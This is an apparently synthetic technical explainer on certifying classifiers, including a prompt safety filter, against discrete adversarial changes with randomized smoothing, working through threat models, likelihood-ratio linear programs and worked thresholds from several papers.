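# Certifying robustness when only some input features can be attacked, and only by discrete changes

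## Restricted discrete attacks and how smoothing certifies against them

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a digit to a scanned numeral or "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make even an accurate classifier return the wrong label, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits changes the label of a given input. Randomized smoothing produces such proofs without examining the classifier's internals. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input, returns the most common label, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the input can change without changing that label. Much of the work on the method concerns attackers who change every number in the input by a small amount. Other attackers can change only some features, and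 can set each of those only to one of a few values.

*Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A classifier decides whether a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, is a 4, after the image has been shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and every pixel turned black or white. The attacker may flip only 17 particular pixels out of the 256, so each image has 2^17 = 131,072 possible versions, including the original. The task is to prove that none of them, or none within some number of flips, changes the answer. The paper is mainly about a quantum algorithm for computing the vote, but the attacker it describes makes equal sense on an ordinary computer.

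### Defining the attacker

A threat model specifies exactly what the attacker can do. Here, that means which features can change, to which values, and how many at once. Each of these can be chosen separately.

Let the input x have M features. The attacker can change N of them, called the attackable set; in the example, M is 256 and N is 17. Each attackable feature x_i has one alternative value, which Wollschläger and colleagues write as p(x_i, i). For a black pixel, the alternative is white. The perturbation set contains every input made by switching any subset of the attackable features to their alternatives, so it has 2^N members. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two groups of indices, but the intended meaning is clear from the surrounding text.) The budget r limits the attacker to members that differ from x in at most r features.

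The budget limits how many pixels an attacker can change, and the attackable set limits which ones. With a budget of three, an attacker can produce 834 images if confined to the 17 pixels and 2,796,417 if free to change any of the 256. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020), which deals mainly with graphs, sets separate budgets for additions (a 0 becomes a 1) and deletions (a 1 becomes a 0), since adding a link to a social network and removing one may differ greatly in difficulty.

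In the window example, the defender knows in advance which pixels are at risk, but often the defender knows only how many. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, let the attacker change any r coordinates of the input, each to any of its permitted values. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, consider an attacker who controls up to r members of a social network, where it isn't known beforehand which members. A proof against r changes at unknown places also covers r changes inside any given window, but a proof for the window doesn't cover changes outside it, such as a change to pixel 18. When the places are unknown, defenders sometimes use ablation, which hides features from the classifier instead of altering them.

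An attack can be discrete even when the data are continuous. Wollschläger and colleagues give the example of a colour photograph in which the attacker can corrupt up to N pixels. Each attackable pixel is either corrupted or left alone, so a string of N bits can describe any possible attack. Their reduction requires the change to pair each original value with one alternative, so that applying it twice restores the original. One can then define a new classifier that takes a bit string, builds the corresponding photograph and passes it to the original classifier. Any guarantee for the new classifier carries over to the original. The guarantee holds only if corrupting a pixel means changing it to one particular colour, fixed beforehand. It does not cover an attacker who can paint the pixel any colour, or one who slightly dims the rest of the picture.

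### What a certificate adds to a failed attack

Suppose an engineer tries ten thousand of the 131,072 images and the label never changes. This is somewhat reassuring, but as Lee and colleagues point out, when one technique fails to find an adversarial example, another might still find one. This has happened before. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a later attack broke model distillation, which its proponents had put forward as a robust defence, and that most early best-effort defences were also broken soon after publication.

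Scholten and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack on an input succeeds with five flips and a certificate covers three, the largest number of flips the model withstands is three or four. A missing certificate doesn't prove that an input can be attacked, because most scalable methods are conservative and may fail to certify an input even when no successful attack on it exists.

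Checking every combination of pixel values an attacker could choose is feasible for a window of 17 pixels, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional pixel and reaches 2^256 for the full image. Smoothing avoids this enumeration by turning the classifier into one whose behaviour near x we can bound from its behaviour at x.

### From the base classifier to the vote

The construction starts from any classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, we make a noisy copy by flipping each of the 17 pixels independently with some fixed probability (Wollschläger and colleagues use 0.3), and the base classifier labels the copy. The smoothed classifier outputs the label with the largest total weight over all possible copies, where each copy is weighted by its probability. That total is the clean vote probability, p_A. "Clean" means that the copies come from the image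 before any attack.

The vote is hard to overturn because any noisy copy of the attacked image could also have come from the clean image, only with a different probability. If the attacker flips one pixel, the noise flips it back in 30% of the attacked image's copies and makes the same flip in 30% of the clean image's copies. Since the two distributions of copies overlap, the votes cannot differ too much between them.

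The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may remain fragile, and it must also classify noisy inputs well, or the majority will be small or wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore train it on noisy images. They find that more noise allows certificates against larger attacks but lowers accuracy against small ones.

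### The least robust classifier with the same vote

For a given attacked image x̃, label A still wins if the base classifier assigns it to more than half of x̃'s noisy copies. (This condition is also necessary when there are only two labels; with more, A might win with a smaller share.) But smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box, and we know only p_A, the fraction of x's noisy copies that it labels A. We therefore consider all classifiers with the same p_A and find the one that assigns A to the smallest fraction of x̃'s noisy copies. If this worst-case classifier still assigns A to more than half of them, so does the real one.

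A result on statistical testing that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 identifies the least robust classifier without a search through every conceivable one. The likelihood ratio of a possible copy z is the probability of drawing z around the attacked image divided by the probability of drawing it around the clean one. The least robust classifier assigns A to copies in order of increasing ratio, starting with those that are typical of the clean image and rare around the attacked one, until their total probability around the clean image reaches p_A. This order keeps the total probability of A around the attacked image as low as possible.

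For discrete noise this becomes a small linear program. Group the copies into regions within which the likelihood ratio is constant. Let r_i be the probability that a copy drawn around x falls in region i, and r̃_i the same probability around x̃. Let h_i, between 0 and 1, be the share of region i that the hypothetical classifier labels A. Then

minimise Σ h_i r̃_i subject to Σ h_i r_i = p_A and 0 ≤ h_i ≤ 1.

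Lee and colleagues showed that a greedy procedure solves the program exactly. It sorts the regions by likelihood ratio, sets h_i = 1 from the lowest ratio upwards, and takes a fraction of the region in which the total reaches p_A. (They and Bojchevski and colleagues use the inverse ratio, which only reverses the sorting.) Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, explain that the fraction is necessary because with discrete noise many copies share the same ratio, so a simple cut-off would overshoot p_A. They call the program a fractional knapsack, after the packing problem of the same form.

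An attack that flips two pixels is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the flip probability is 0.3 and p_A is 0.95. For each copy, all that matters is how many of the two attacked pixels match the clean image.

| Attacked pixels that match the clean image | Probability around clean image | Probability around attacked image | Likelihood ratio | Share labelled A in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
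| both | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1 |
| one | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0.09 | 0.49 | 5.44 | 0.44 |

The top two rows use up 0.91 of the 0.95, and the remaining 0.04 comes from the last row. Around the attacked image, these shares add up to 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.22, or about 0.73. This is more than one half, so no choice of two flips can change the label. Repeating the sum gives 0.60 for three flips, 0.53 for four and 0.43 for five, so the certificate holds for up to four flips.

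The other 15 pixels of the window do not appear in the table because the noise affects them identically around both images, so they cancel out of every ratio. For a given flip probability, the size of the window therefore affects the certificate only through p_A. Bojchevski and colleagues used this cancellation to build an efficient algorithm that needs only r + 1 regions for r flipped bits, whatever the size of the input. Lee and colleagues had earlier used a partition that could grow with the square of the input's dimension. For full-size photographs, their calculation took about four days for each combination of noise level and r, though the result can be reused for any model.

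The program can also be solved in reverse to find how large the vote p_A must be to certify a given number of flips. At a flip probability of 0.3, p_A must exceed 0.786 for one flip, 0.900 for two, 0.906 for three, 0.944 for four, 0.971 for five and roughly 0.9996 for all 17.

### The Gaussian formula, and how the ideas arrived

Smoothing began with continuous noise. Lecuyer and colleagues (circulated in 2018, published at a conference in 2019) presented it as a certified defence that worked on large networks. They borrowed from differential privacy, which adds randomness to a database query so that no single record affects the answer much. Treating pixels as records, they used the same mathematics to limit how much a few altered pixels can affect a prediction. Their bound was valid but loose. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found the exact bound for Gaussian noise, and Lee and colleagues found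 the exact bound for discrete noise.

The Gaussian result has a famously simple form. If the noise adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ to every feature, the label cannot change under any perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof is the argument above with continuous ratios. The least robust classifier turns out to be a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers the vote to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and this stays above one half exactly as long as d is less than the radius. Since the likelihood ratio now varies continuously, there are no ties to split and no program to solve.

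This formula also applies to black-and-white images, because flipping r pixels moves the image a distance of √r, but it certifies fewer flips than the discrete calculation. Lee and colleagues observe that adding Gaussian noise and then rounding each pixel to black or white is equivalent to flipping pixels at random. A flip probability of 0.3 corresponds to a σ of about 0.95, and with p_A = 0.95 the Gaussian radius is then 1.57, enough for two flips where the linear program certified four. For a single smoothed model on MNIST, they measured an average certified budget of 3.46 pixels with the discrete calculation and 1.80 with the Gaussian one. The Gaussian budget is smaller because its proof also covers classifiers that use shades of grey, which rounding removes.

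Looser general-purpose bounds similarly weaken the certificate. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) use a bound that depends only on an overall distance between the two noise distributions and reduces to a one-line formula for independent flips. At the values in the example, this bound also certifies at most two flips.

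### Estimating the vote

All this assumes we know p_A. For 17 pixels, a computer can calculate it exactly by adding up the 131,072 weighted answers. For much larger inputs, we have to estimate p_A by sampling, so the certificate holds only with some level of statistical confidence.

The standard procedure, from Cohen and colleagues, draws two separate batches of noisy copies. The first, of 100 copies in their experiments, is used only to guess the most common label. The second, of 100,000, is used to measure how often that label occurs. Using the same batch for both would favour a label that was overrepresented in it by chance. If the label occurs K times in n copies, the raw share K/n could easily exceed the true p_A, so the procedure replaces it with a lower confidence bound, usually the one that Clopper and Pearson described in 1934. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction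 Functions* (2026) defines this bound as the success probability at which the chance of K or more successes in n draws is exactly α, the accepted risk of error. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and n − K + 1, or zero if K is zero. Approximate intervals are simpler, but *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that they can overestimate when samples are few or probabilities extreme, and large certificates need vote shares very close to 1.

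Replacing p_A with a lower bound is safe because the worst-case vote rises with p_A. If the bound is at or below the true value, the certificate may understate robustness but cannot overstate it. The certificate can be false only if the bound exceeds the true value, which happens with probability at most α, so the certificate is usually said to hold with confidence 1 − α. This probability is over the random draw of noisy copies, not the attacker's choices, and it applies to each input separately. At α = 0.001, the value Cohen and colleagues use, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

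The number of samples also limits how many flips one can certify. If all n copies receive the same label, the bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1. With α = 0.001, a hundred unanimous copies give a bound of 0.933, which certifies three flips by the thresholds above. A thousand give 0.993 and certify nine flips, and a hundred thousand give 0.99993 and certify all 17.

The bound is valid only if the vote counts every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which the base classifier is unsure and take the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this breaks the ordinary Gaussian certificate. If a system discards nine copies in ten and label A wins nine tenths of the rest, the reported vote is 0.9, but the probability that a copy is kept and receives label A is 0.09, and the proof uses the second number.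 In one of their examples, the standard formula applied to the reported vote gives a certified radius of 0.19, although the label changes at 0.10. Their general remedy is to keep the discarded copies in the denominator. The linear program must also include them, since its constraint refers to all copies.

When the lower bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains, returning neither a label nor a certificate. *Robust Privacy* (2026) insists that these cases be counted openly, because leaving them out overstates the guarantee. Predicting without certifying takes fewer copies, but the system still abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. They also note that an attacker who stays within the certified limit cannot change the winner, but may be able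 to make the vote so close that the system keeps abstaining.

Performance is usually summarized by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at a stated budget. An abstention counts as a failure. For Lee and colleagues' MNIST model, with the attacker free to choose any pixels, certified accuracy was 92.1% at a budget of one flip and 77.4% at two. They then checked every possible attack at those budgets and found that the true figures were 95.4% and 92.6%. The certificate therefore missed about 3% of test images that were robust at one flip, and about 15% at two. Lee and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the worst-case argument, which has to hold for every possible classifier with the same vote.

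## The case for adding noise only to the features that can be attacked

Noise makes an image harder to classify, so a defender has good reason to add no more than the proof needs. At a flip probability of 0.3, noise confined to the window changes about 5 of its 17 pixels, while noise over the whole 16-by-16 image changes about 77 pixels. If the attacker can change only the window, the other 72 flips seem to do nothing to strengthen the guarantee. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore add noise only to the features the attacker can change. They then show that certifying such a classifier is the same problem as certifying a classifier of bit strings, for which Bojchevski and colleagues had already found an efficient method.

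### From attacks to bit strings

If J stands for the attackable set and p(x_j, j), as before, for the one alternative to x_j, the perturbation set is

P_x = { y : y_j = x_j for j outside J, and y_j is x_j or p(x_j, j) for j in J }.

This form corrects the apparently swapped indices in the paper's equation 19. There are two smaller errors nearby. The list of fixed features stops at N − 1 instead of M − 1, and the formula for the bit string uses the clean value x_j instead of the value in the perturbed input. Read literally, that formula would give every member of the set the same string. None of these errors affects the argument below.

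1. For each attackable feature, label one of its two values 0 and the other 1. Every member y of P_x then has a string η(y) of N bits, and every string belongs to exactly one member. There are 2^N of each. (The alternative has to differ from the original, or two strings would describe the same input.)
2. Define a classifier f on strings. To classify a string b, build the input η⁻¹(b), with the features outside J copied from x, and pass it to the base classifier.
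3. Let the noise switch each attackable feature independently, with probability p₊ if its label is 0 and p₋ if its label is 1. Flip the bits of strings with the same probabilities. For any two members y and z, the chance that noise turns z into y then equals the chance that it turns η(z) into η(y).
4. Add up these chances over every y that the base classifier labels A. The total is the vote for A around z, and by step 3 it equals the vote for A that f receives around η(z).
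5. An attacked input z differs from x in k features exactly when η(z) differs from η(x) in k bits. So if no r flips can change the smoothed label of η(x), no r changes can alter the smoothed label of x.

The five steps do not depend on what kind of numbers the features are. The paper allows bits, integers, real numbers and complex numbers, so the steps also cover the colour photograph with corrupted pixels. Each photograph produces its own f, so the certificate applies only to that photograph.

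### Why the alternative must undo itself

Step 4 counts only copies in P_x, even when the noise starts from an attacked input z. This is valid only if noise around z never leaves P_x. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore require that applying the change twice restores the original value: p(p(x_j, j), j) = x_j. Each feature then has the same two possible values whichever one the attacker has chosen, so every z in P_x has the same perturbation set as x.

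The condition also matters in practice because the defender never sees x and must draw the noisy copies from z alone. When all members share one perturbation set, the defender can draw the right copies without knowing whether an attack took place.

The bit calculation assumes that noise can reach both values from either one, which fails when the perturbation halves a pixel's brightness. Take a pixel with brightness 200 and noise that halves it with probability 0.3. Copies of the clean image show 200 in 70% of cases and 100 in 30%. If the attacker halves the pixel first, the copies show 100 in 70% of cases and 50 in 30%, so the two groups share only the value 100. Suppose p_A is 0.85. The least robust classifier assigns A to every copy with brightness 200, which accounts for 0.70, and to half of those with brightness 100, which accounts for the other 0.15. Around the attacked image, its vote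 for A is then only 0.35. The bit calculation would put the worst case at 0.65, leading to a false certificate.

Inverting a pixel's colour meets the condition, since inverting it again restores it. Painting a pixel red does not, because a defender who receives a red pixel cannot tell what colour it was. But the five steps still work, with p₋ = 0, if the noise only paints pixels red, because every noisy copy of an attacked image then stays in P_x. One-way noise therefore needs a weaker condition than the paper states. Noise around an attacked input must stay inside P_x, but the attacked input's own perturbation set need not be all of P_x.

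The paper relies on this implicitly. In its text experiment, the attacker removes neutral words from a film review, and removing a word a second time doesn't restore it. Strictly, this violates the stated condition unless each gap is paired with the word it replaced. The certificate still holds because the noise removes words and never restores them.

The main text of the paper also describes the bit noise as having p₋ = 0 in general. This matches the noise around the clean input, where p₋ has no effect because the string is all zeros. Around an attacked input, noise that works in both directions can switch a feature back, so p₋ cannot be 0. The appendix handles this correctly by using two probabilities.

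### Separate noise for zeros and ones

Bojchevski and colleagues wanted two probabilities because much discrete data consists mostly of zeros. One of their examples is Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations, with an average of about six links per paper. Flipping every possible link with a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random links, or about 28 per paper, and obscure the real structure. They therefore turn a 0 into a 1 with a small probability p₊ and a 1 into a 0 with a larger probability p₋. For the words that describe each paper, one of their settings is p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6.

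The attacker has two budgets as well, r_a for additions and r_d for deletions. The worst attack uses both in full, so it is enough to consider an attacked string that differs from the clean one in exactly r_a + r_d places. Take a noisy copy and let k be the number of those places in which it departs from the clean string. Multiplying out the probabilities, place by place, gives the likelihood ratio

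((1 − p₋)/p₊)^(k − r_d) × ((1 − p₊)/p₋)^(k − r_a).

(The paper writes the inverse of this ratio.) The ratio depends only on k, the total number of attacked bits at which a copy differs from the clean string, and not on whether the attacker added or deleted those bits, so r_a + r_d + 1 regions suffice. Each additional difference multiplies the ratio by (1 − p₊)(1 − p₋)/(p₊p₋), which is more than 1 when p₊ + p₋ < 1, so ordering the regions by k already sorts them for the greedy procedure.

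The probability of each region around the clean string is the chance of getting k heads from r_a coins that land heads with probability p₊ and r_d coins that land heads with probability p₋. A short recursion computes this probability, and multiplying it by the ratio gives the region's probability around the attacked string. For one addition and one deletion at p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, the regions are as follows.

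| Attacked bits in which the copy departs from the clean string | Probability around clean string | Probability around attacked string | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 66 |

The top row contributes 0.006 to the attacked vote, so the middle row must contribute more than 0.494 for the worst-case classifier to keep its majority. The clean vote p_A must therefore exceed 0.396 + 0.494 = 0.890.

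The same calculation gives 0.697 for a single deletion and 0.825 for a single addition. If p₊ and p₋ were both 0.01, certifying one change of either kind would take a vote above 0.995. Raising p₋ alone thus makes additions much easier to certify, even though the noise adds no more ones than before, because the noise now has a 60% chance of deleting a 1 that the attacker adds.

Certifying r changes of any kind requires checking every split of r into additions and deletions. The answer for each split depends only on p_A, the two budgets and the two probabilities, so inputs with the same p_A share a certificate that only has to be computed once. This method took 2.5 milliseconds to do the ImageNet calculation that took Lee and colleagues four days, and it gave the same certified accuracy.

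For more than two labels, Bojchevski and colleagues offer a less strict test than requiring a majority. They compute the lowest vote the leading label could have around the attacked string and the highest vote the runner-up could have, and certify if the leader is still ahead. They compute the runner-up's vote with a greedy pass that starts at the opposite end of the regions. This test needs bounds on the votes for all the labels at once, so each bound gets only a fraction of the permitted error, which weakens the test a little. In most of their experiments it certified slightly more than the majority test, but it did worse at large budgets.

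### Noise that can undo a change and noise that cannot

When p₊ and p₋ are equal, as in the window example, additions and deletions are interchangeable, so the thresholds quoted in the previous section for a flip probability of 0.3 are easy to reproduce. For each threshold, the worst-case classifier takes whole regions until the next one would push the attacked vote past one half, and then takes only part of that region.

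| Flips | Clean vote from whole regions | Attacked vote from whole regions | Ratio in the next region | p_A must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 2.33 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.216 | 2.33 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.916 | 0.348 | 5.44 | 0.944 |

For three flips, for instance, the attacked vote is still 0.284 short. At a ratio of 2.33, making up the difference requires 0.122 of clean vote, so the threshold is 0.784 + 0.122 = 0.906. The threshold rises unevenly with the number of flips because there are so few regions. For two flips, the missing votes come from copies that are equally likely around both images, so each requires a full clean vote. For three flips, each requires less than half a clean vote, and the threshold barely rises.

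Word removal works differently. Suppose the noise removes each neutral word with probability q, and the attacker has removed r of them. In every noisy copy of the attacked text, all r words are missing. Around the clean text this happens only if the noise removes all r by itself, with probability q^r. In the remaining copies of the clean text at least one of the words survives, and such copies can never arise from the attacked text. The worst-case classifier assigns A to all of these first, which uses up 1 − q^r of its clean vote and contributes nothing after the attack. Whatever is left counts for 1/q^r times as much around the attacked text:

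(p_A − (1 − q^r)) / q^r > 1/2, which means p_A > 1 − q^r/2.

At q = 0.2, the clean vote must exceed 0.90 for one removed word, 0.98 for two and 0.996 for three. It is fairer to compare removal noise with reversible noise at equal strength. At 0.3, the thresholds for one to four words are 0.850, 0.955, 0.987 and 0.996 with removal noise, and 0.786, 0.900, 0.906 and 0.944 with reversible flips.

The gap widens quickly because the permitted share of dissenting copies, q^r/2, is multiplied by q for each additional word removed. When the defender has to estimate the vote, a hundred thousand unanimous copies are enough to certify only five removed words at q = 0.2, whereas the same number was enough for all 17 flips in the window.

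If the attacker works against the direction of the noise, the formula changes again. Let the noise only delete, with probability s, and let the attacker only add. Every copy of the clean input can now arise from the attacked one, provided the noise deletes all r additions, which it does with probability s^r. The worst-case vote is s^r p_A (for any p_A below 1), so certification requires p_A > 1/(2s^r). No vote is large enough unless s^r exceeds one half. At s = 0.8 the limit is three additions. (Bojchevski and colleagues cover both directions in an appendix. It prints the same exponent for the clean and the attacked input, but the clean one should count deletions and the attacked one additions.)

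Noise that only adds edges can certify against deletions if it adds them with high enough probability. In the quantum paper's experiment on small graphs, Wollschläger and colleagues use noise that adds edges with probability 0.3 and never deletes any. They correctly say that they cannot certify against an attacker's deletions, but they attribute this to the lack of deletion noise. The cause is that their noise restores a deleted edge with probability 0.3, which is less than one half. At 0.8, it would certify one deletion for any p_A above 0.625. Similarly, Bojchevski and colleagues used noise that only deletes and certified about two additions on average in their word data.

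### Features with more than two values

A pixel in an ordinary photograph has 256 brightness levels, and an attacker may be able to choose any of them. The bit-string proof extends to this case if we use strings over K symbols instead of bits. The perturbation set then has K^N members, and from every member the attacker must again have the same K choices for each attackable feature.

Lee and colleagues use noise that keeps each feature with some probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other values, chosen uniformly. Call the replacement probability β, so that the chance of landing on any particular other value is ε = β/(K − 1). Where the attacker has changed a feature, a noisy copy can show the clean value, the attacker's value or some third value. A third value is equally likely around both inputs and drops out of the ratio. What remains is

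(ε/(1 − β))^(a − b),

where a counts the changed features that show the clean value and b those that show the attacker's. Since a − b runs from −r to r, there are 2r + 1 regions whatever the value of K. When zeros and non-zeros have separate flip probabilities, Bojchevski and colleagues put the number at no more than (r + 1)², and the attacker then has three budgets, one of them for changing a non-zero value into another non-zero value.

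The cost of computing the certificate doesn't grow with K, but the vote it requires can. For one changed feature and β below one half, solving the linear program gives

p_A > 1 − ε/(2(1 − β)).

At β = 0.3 the threshold is 0.786 for a feature with two possible values, 0.893 for three, 0.976 for ten and 0.9992 for 256. Reversible noise helps because it sometimes changes the clean value to the attacker's value, and the attacker's value back to the clean one. Both changes are rare when the feature has many possible values.

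Stronger noise lowers the thresholds. Once β passes one half, the copies with third values can decide the majority vote on their own, because they make up more than half of all copies and contain no trace of whether the attacker changed the feature. At β = 0.8 and K = 256, the setting that Bojchevski and colleagues report for ImageNet, the thresholds fall to 0.697 for one change and 0.854 for two. The drawback is that four in five colour values in each copy are random.

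### Tokens added to the end of a prompt

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Delattre and colleagues study a safety filter for prompts that combine text and an image, where the attacker may append up to d tokens to try to make an unsafe prompt look safe. They fill the end of each prompt with padding symbols so that all prompts have the same length. Appending a token then means replacing a padding symbol, so the attack consists of discrete changes at known places. The noise can be limited to those places, which leaves the user's own words intact.

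One natural choice of noise is masking, which replaces each of these tokens by a fixed blank symbol with probability β. It is a random form of ablation. Take a position where the attacker has put a token. Around the clean prompt, a copy shows either padding or the blank there, and around the attacked prompt it shows either the attacker's token or the blank. The only copies that both prompts can produce are those in which all d positions are blank. They have probability β^d on each side, and hence a likelihood ratio of 1. The worst-case classifier spends its clean vote on all the other copies first, so its vote after the attack is

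p_A − (1 − β^d), or zero if that is negative.

Even a unanimous vote on the clean input gives a bound of only β^d. At β = 0.25, the rate that Delattre and colleagues use in most experiments, the bound is 0.25 for one token, 0.063 for two and 0.016 for three. An ordinary majority vote needs a bound above 0.5, so it could not certify robustness to even one appended token. Their filter can still certify some prompts because it flags a prompt if more than 0.0046% of its copies look unsafe, but with three tokens p_A must exceed 0.984 for the bound to be above zero.

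Word removal is also one-way, but it could certify several changes because the attacker could also only remove words. The attacked text was therefore a possible noisy copy of the clean one. Masking never produces the attacker's tokens or restores the padding, so it can only make the two texts match by hiding all their differences at once.

Delattre and colleagues therefore use uniform replacement, which swaps a token for a random one from the vocabulary. Every copy can then come from either the clean or the attacked prompt, so every part of the clean vote keeps some weight after an attack. For one appended token, with β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, masking guarantees a vote of 0.24, while uniform replacement over an alphabet of ten symbols guarantees 0.73, well over half.

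The gain from uniform replacement depends on the size of the vocabulary, however. With 32,000 tokens, the guarantee in the same example is 0.240008. By the formula for K values, the improvement over masking is only ε, here about eight millionths, unless p_A is within ε of 1. Even 100,000 copies that all agree cannot establish that p_A is that high. So for a single token and a realistic vocabulary, uniform replacement is only very slightly better than masking. In both schemes, the useful copies are those in which the noise has removed everything the attacker wrote, and raising β is the way to get more of them.

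### Lists of synonyms

An attacker who wants a review to read naturally might replace words only with synonyms. Delattre and colleagues list SAFER (Ye et al., 2020) among methods that smooth text with noise such as synonym substitution, character changes or masking. The linear program shows what synonym noise can certify, and when.

Suppose first that synonyms come in closed groups, so that every word in a group has the whole group as its perturbation set. If the noise replaces each word with a uniform draw from its group, the noisy copies have the same distribution whichever synonyms the text contained. Substitutions therefore cannot change the vote, and any p_A above one half certifies every possible combination of them. However, the smoothed classifier can no longer use the information carried by the choice of synonym, such as the difference between "good" and "superb" if they are in the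 same group.

Real synonym lists seldom close up like this. "Large" may be on the list for "big" and "generous" on the list for "large", though nobody would swap "generous" for "big". Let all lists have the same length, and let the list of each attacked word share a fraction s of its entries with the list of its replacement. Copies in which all r attacked words fall in the shared part have probability s^r around both texts. No other copy of the clean text can come from the attacked one. This is the masking calculation with s in place of β, so the condition is

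p_A > 3/2 − s^r.

With 90% overlap, the clean vote must exceed 0.60 for one substitution, 0.69 for two, 0.77 for three and 0.97 for six, and seven cannot be certified. When the overlap differs from word to word, the product of the words' overlap fractions replaces s^r, and the certificate must cover the worst case, in which the attacker picks the words whose lists overlap least with those of their replacements.

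Masking's failure looks less like a special case under this formula, which also explains why synonym noise does well. Most of the noisy copies that synonym noise produces are equally likely before and after the attack, whereas masking at β = 0.25 leaves only a quarter of the copies in common for each attacked token.

### What confining the noise can and cannot change

These thresholds depend on r and the noise (and on K, for features with more than two values), but not on N, because the features the attacker doesn't change cancel out. Certifying two flips requires the same p_A whether the noise covers 17 pixels or all 256. So at a given noise level, confining the noise can help only by raising p_A.

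Confining the noise to the window will usually raise p_A, but no theorem guarantees it. Adding noise to the whole image is the same as adding it outside the window and then inside. The vote under full noise is therefore the average of the confined votes over all possible noisy backgrounds, while the confined p_A is the value for the clean background. For most images this value should be above the average, since an image with a clean background is easier to classify. A base classifier trained only on images with noise everywhere could be an exception, because its training data included no clean backgrounds.

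Noise levels between these extremes are also possible. Bojchevski and colleagues allow each group of features to have its own flip probabilities and budgets, for instance one set for a network's links and another for the words attached to its members. The total number of regions is the product of the number for each group, which stays manageable for two groups but grows quickly with more. Confined noise is the case in which one group has no noise and a budget of zero.

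A defender can also use the gain in p_A to add stronger noise, which lowers the thresholds. At a flip probability of 0.5, each noised bit is random regardless of the input. All 2^N members of the perturbation set then receive the same vote, and any p_A above one half certifies the image against every attack in the window. Such noise would be useless over a whole image, because every copy would be random and every image would get the same label. Noise confined to the window destroys 17 pixels and leaves the classifier the other 239.

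## What the window, graph and text experiments found, and what the vote costs

Wollschläger and colleagues tested confined noise on images, small graphs and film reviews. They kept the attackable set small each time so that they could compute every vote exactly and compare it with a quantum estimate. The experiments therefore show more about how to compute the vote than about how robust real systems are.

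### Images, graphs and reviews

For the image test, they trained a convolutional network on noisy digits with a flip probability of 0.2, then certified it at 0.3. The two values needn't match because the proof holds for any base classifier. They drew 50 validation images at random and asked whether each was a 4, with both the noise and the attacker confined to the 17-pixel window. For each budget, they recorded the share of images whose smoothed label no attack could change. The quantum estimates certified more images as their precision increased, and the authors call the most precise ones a decent approximation to the exact result.

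This share counts images whether or not they are classified correctly, so it isn't certified accuracy. About one MNIST digit in ten is a 4, so a classifier that always answered "not 4" would be right about 90% of the time and would be certified on every image at every budget. The sample is also only 50 images, which gives a share near one half a standard error of 7 percentage points.

In the graph test, the base classifier is a neural network that takes a graph of six nodes and predicts whether it contains a 4-clique, which is four nodes that are all linked to one another. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the graphs at random, linking each pair of nodes with a probability of 65% for graphs with a clique and 30% for those without. The noise adds each missing link with a probability of 30% and removes none, since removing a link would often destroy a clique. The researchers could certify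 most of the 170 graphs against two added links and some against six.

Adding links can create a clique but never destroy one, so a certificate for a graph without a clique might guarantee an answer that the attack has made wrong. This can happen only if the base classifier makes mistakes. If r added links can create a clique, the noise adds those same links with probability 0.3^r, so an accurate classifier gives "no clique" a vote of at most 1 − 0.3^r. That is too low to certify, because certification requires a vote above 1 − 0.3^r/2.

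In the text test, the attacker removes neutral words from IMDB film reviews, and a ready-made sentiment model judges whether each review is positive. The researchers listed 29 neutral words and chose 600 reviews, half of them positive, that each contained around 8 to 10 of them. The noise removed each of these words with probability 0.2 in the main test and 0.5 in a second one. Here too, the certified share rose as the quantum estimate became more precise.

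### Exact and sampled votes

Computing the vote exactly for one image means running the base classifier on all 131,072 versions of the window. This is only about a third more runs than the standard sampling procedure, which uses 100,000 noisy copies, and it leaves no statistical error. With 16 pixels or fewer, enumeration takes fewer runs than sampling. The other two tests need even fewer. A review with ten neutral words has 1,024 versions, and a six-node graph with ten links has 32 versions because only five more links can be added.

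The same table of outputs works for every flip probability, since only the weights change. A defender could even use the table to check every attack directly, without noise. But at 30 pixels it would have more than a billion entries.

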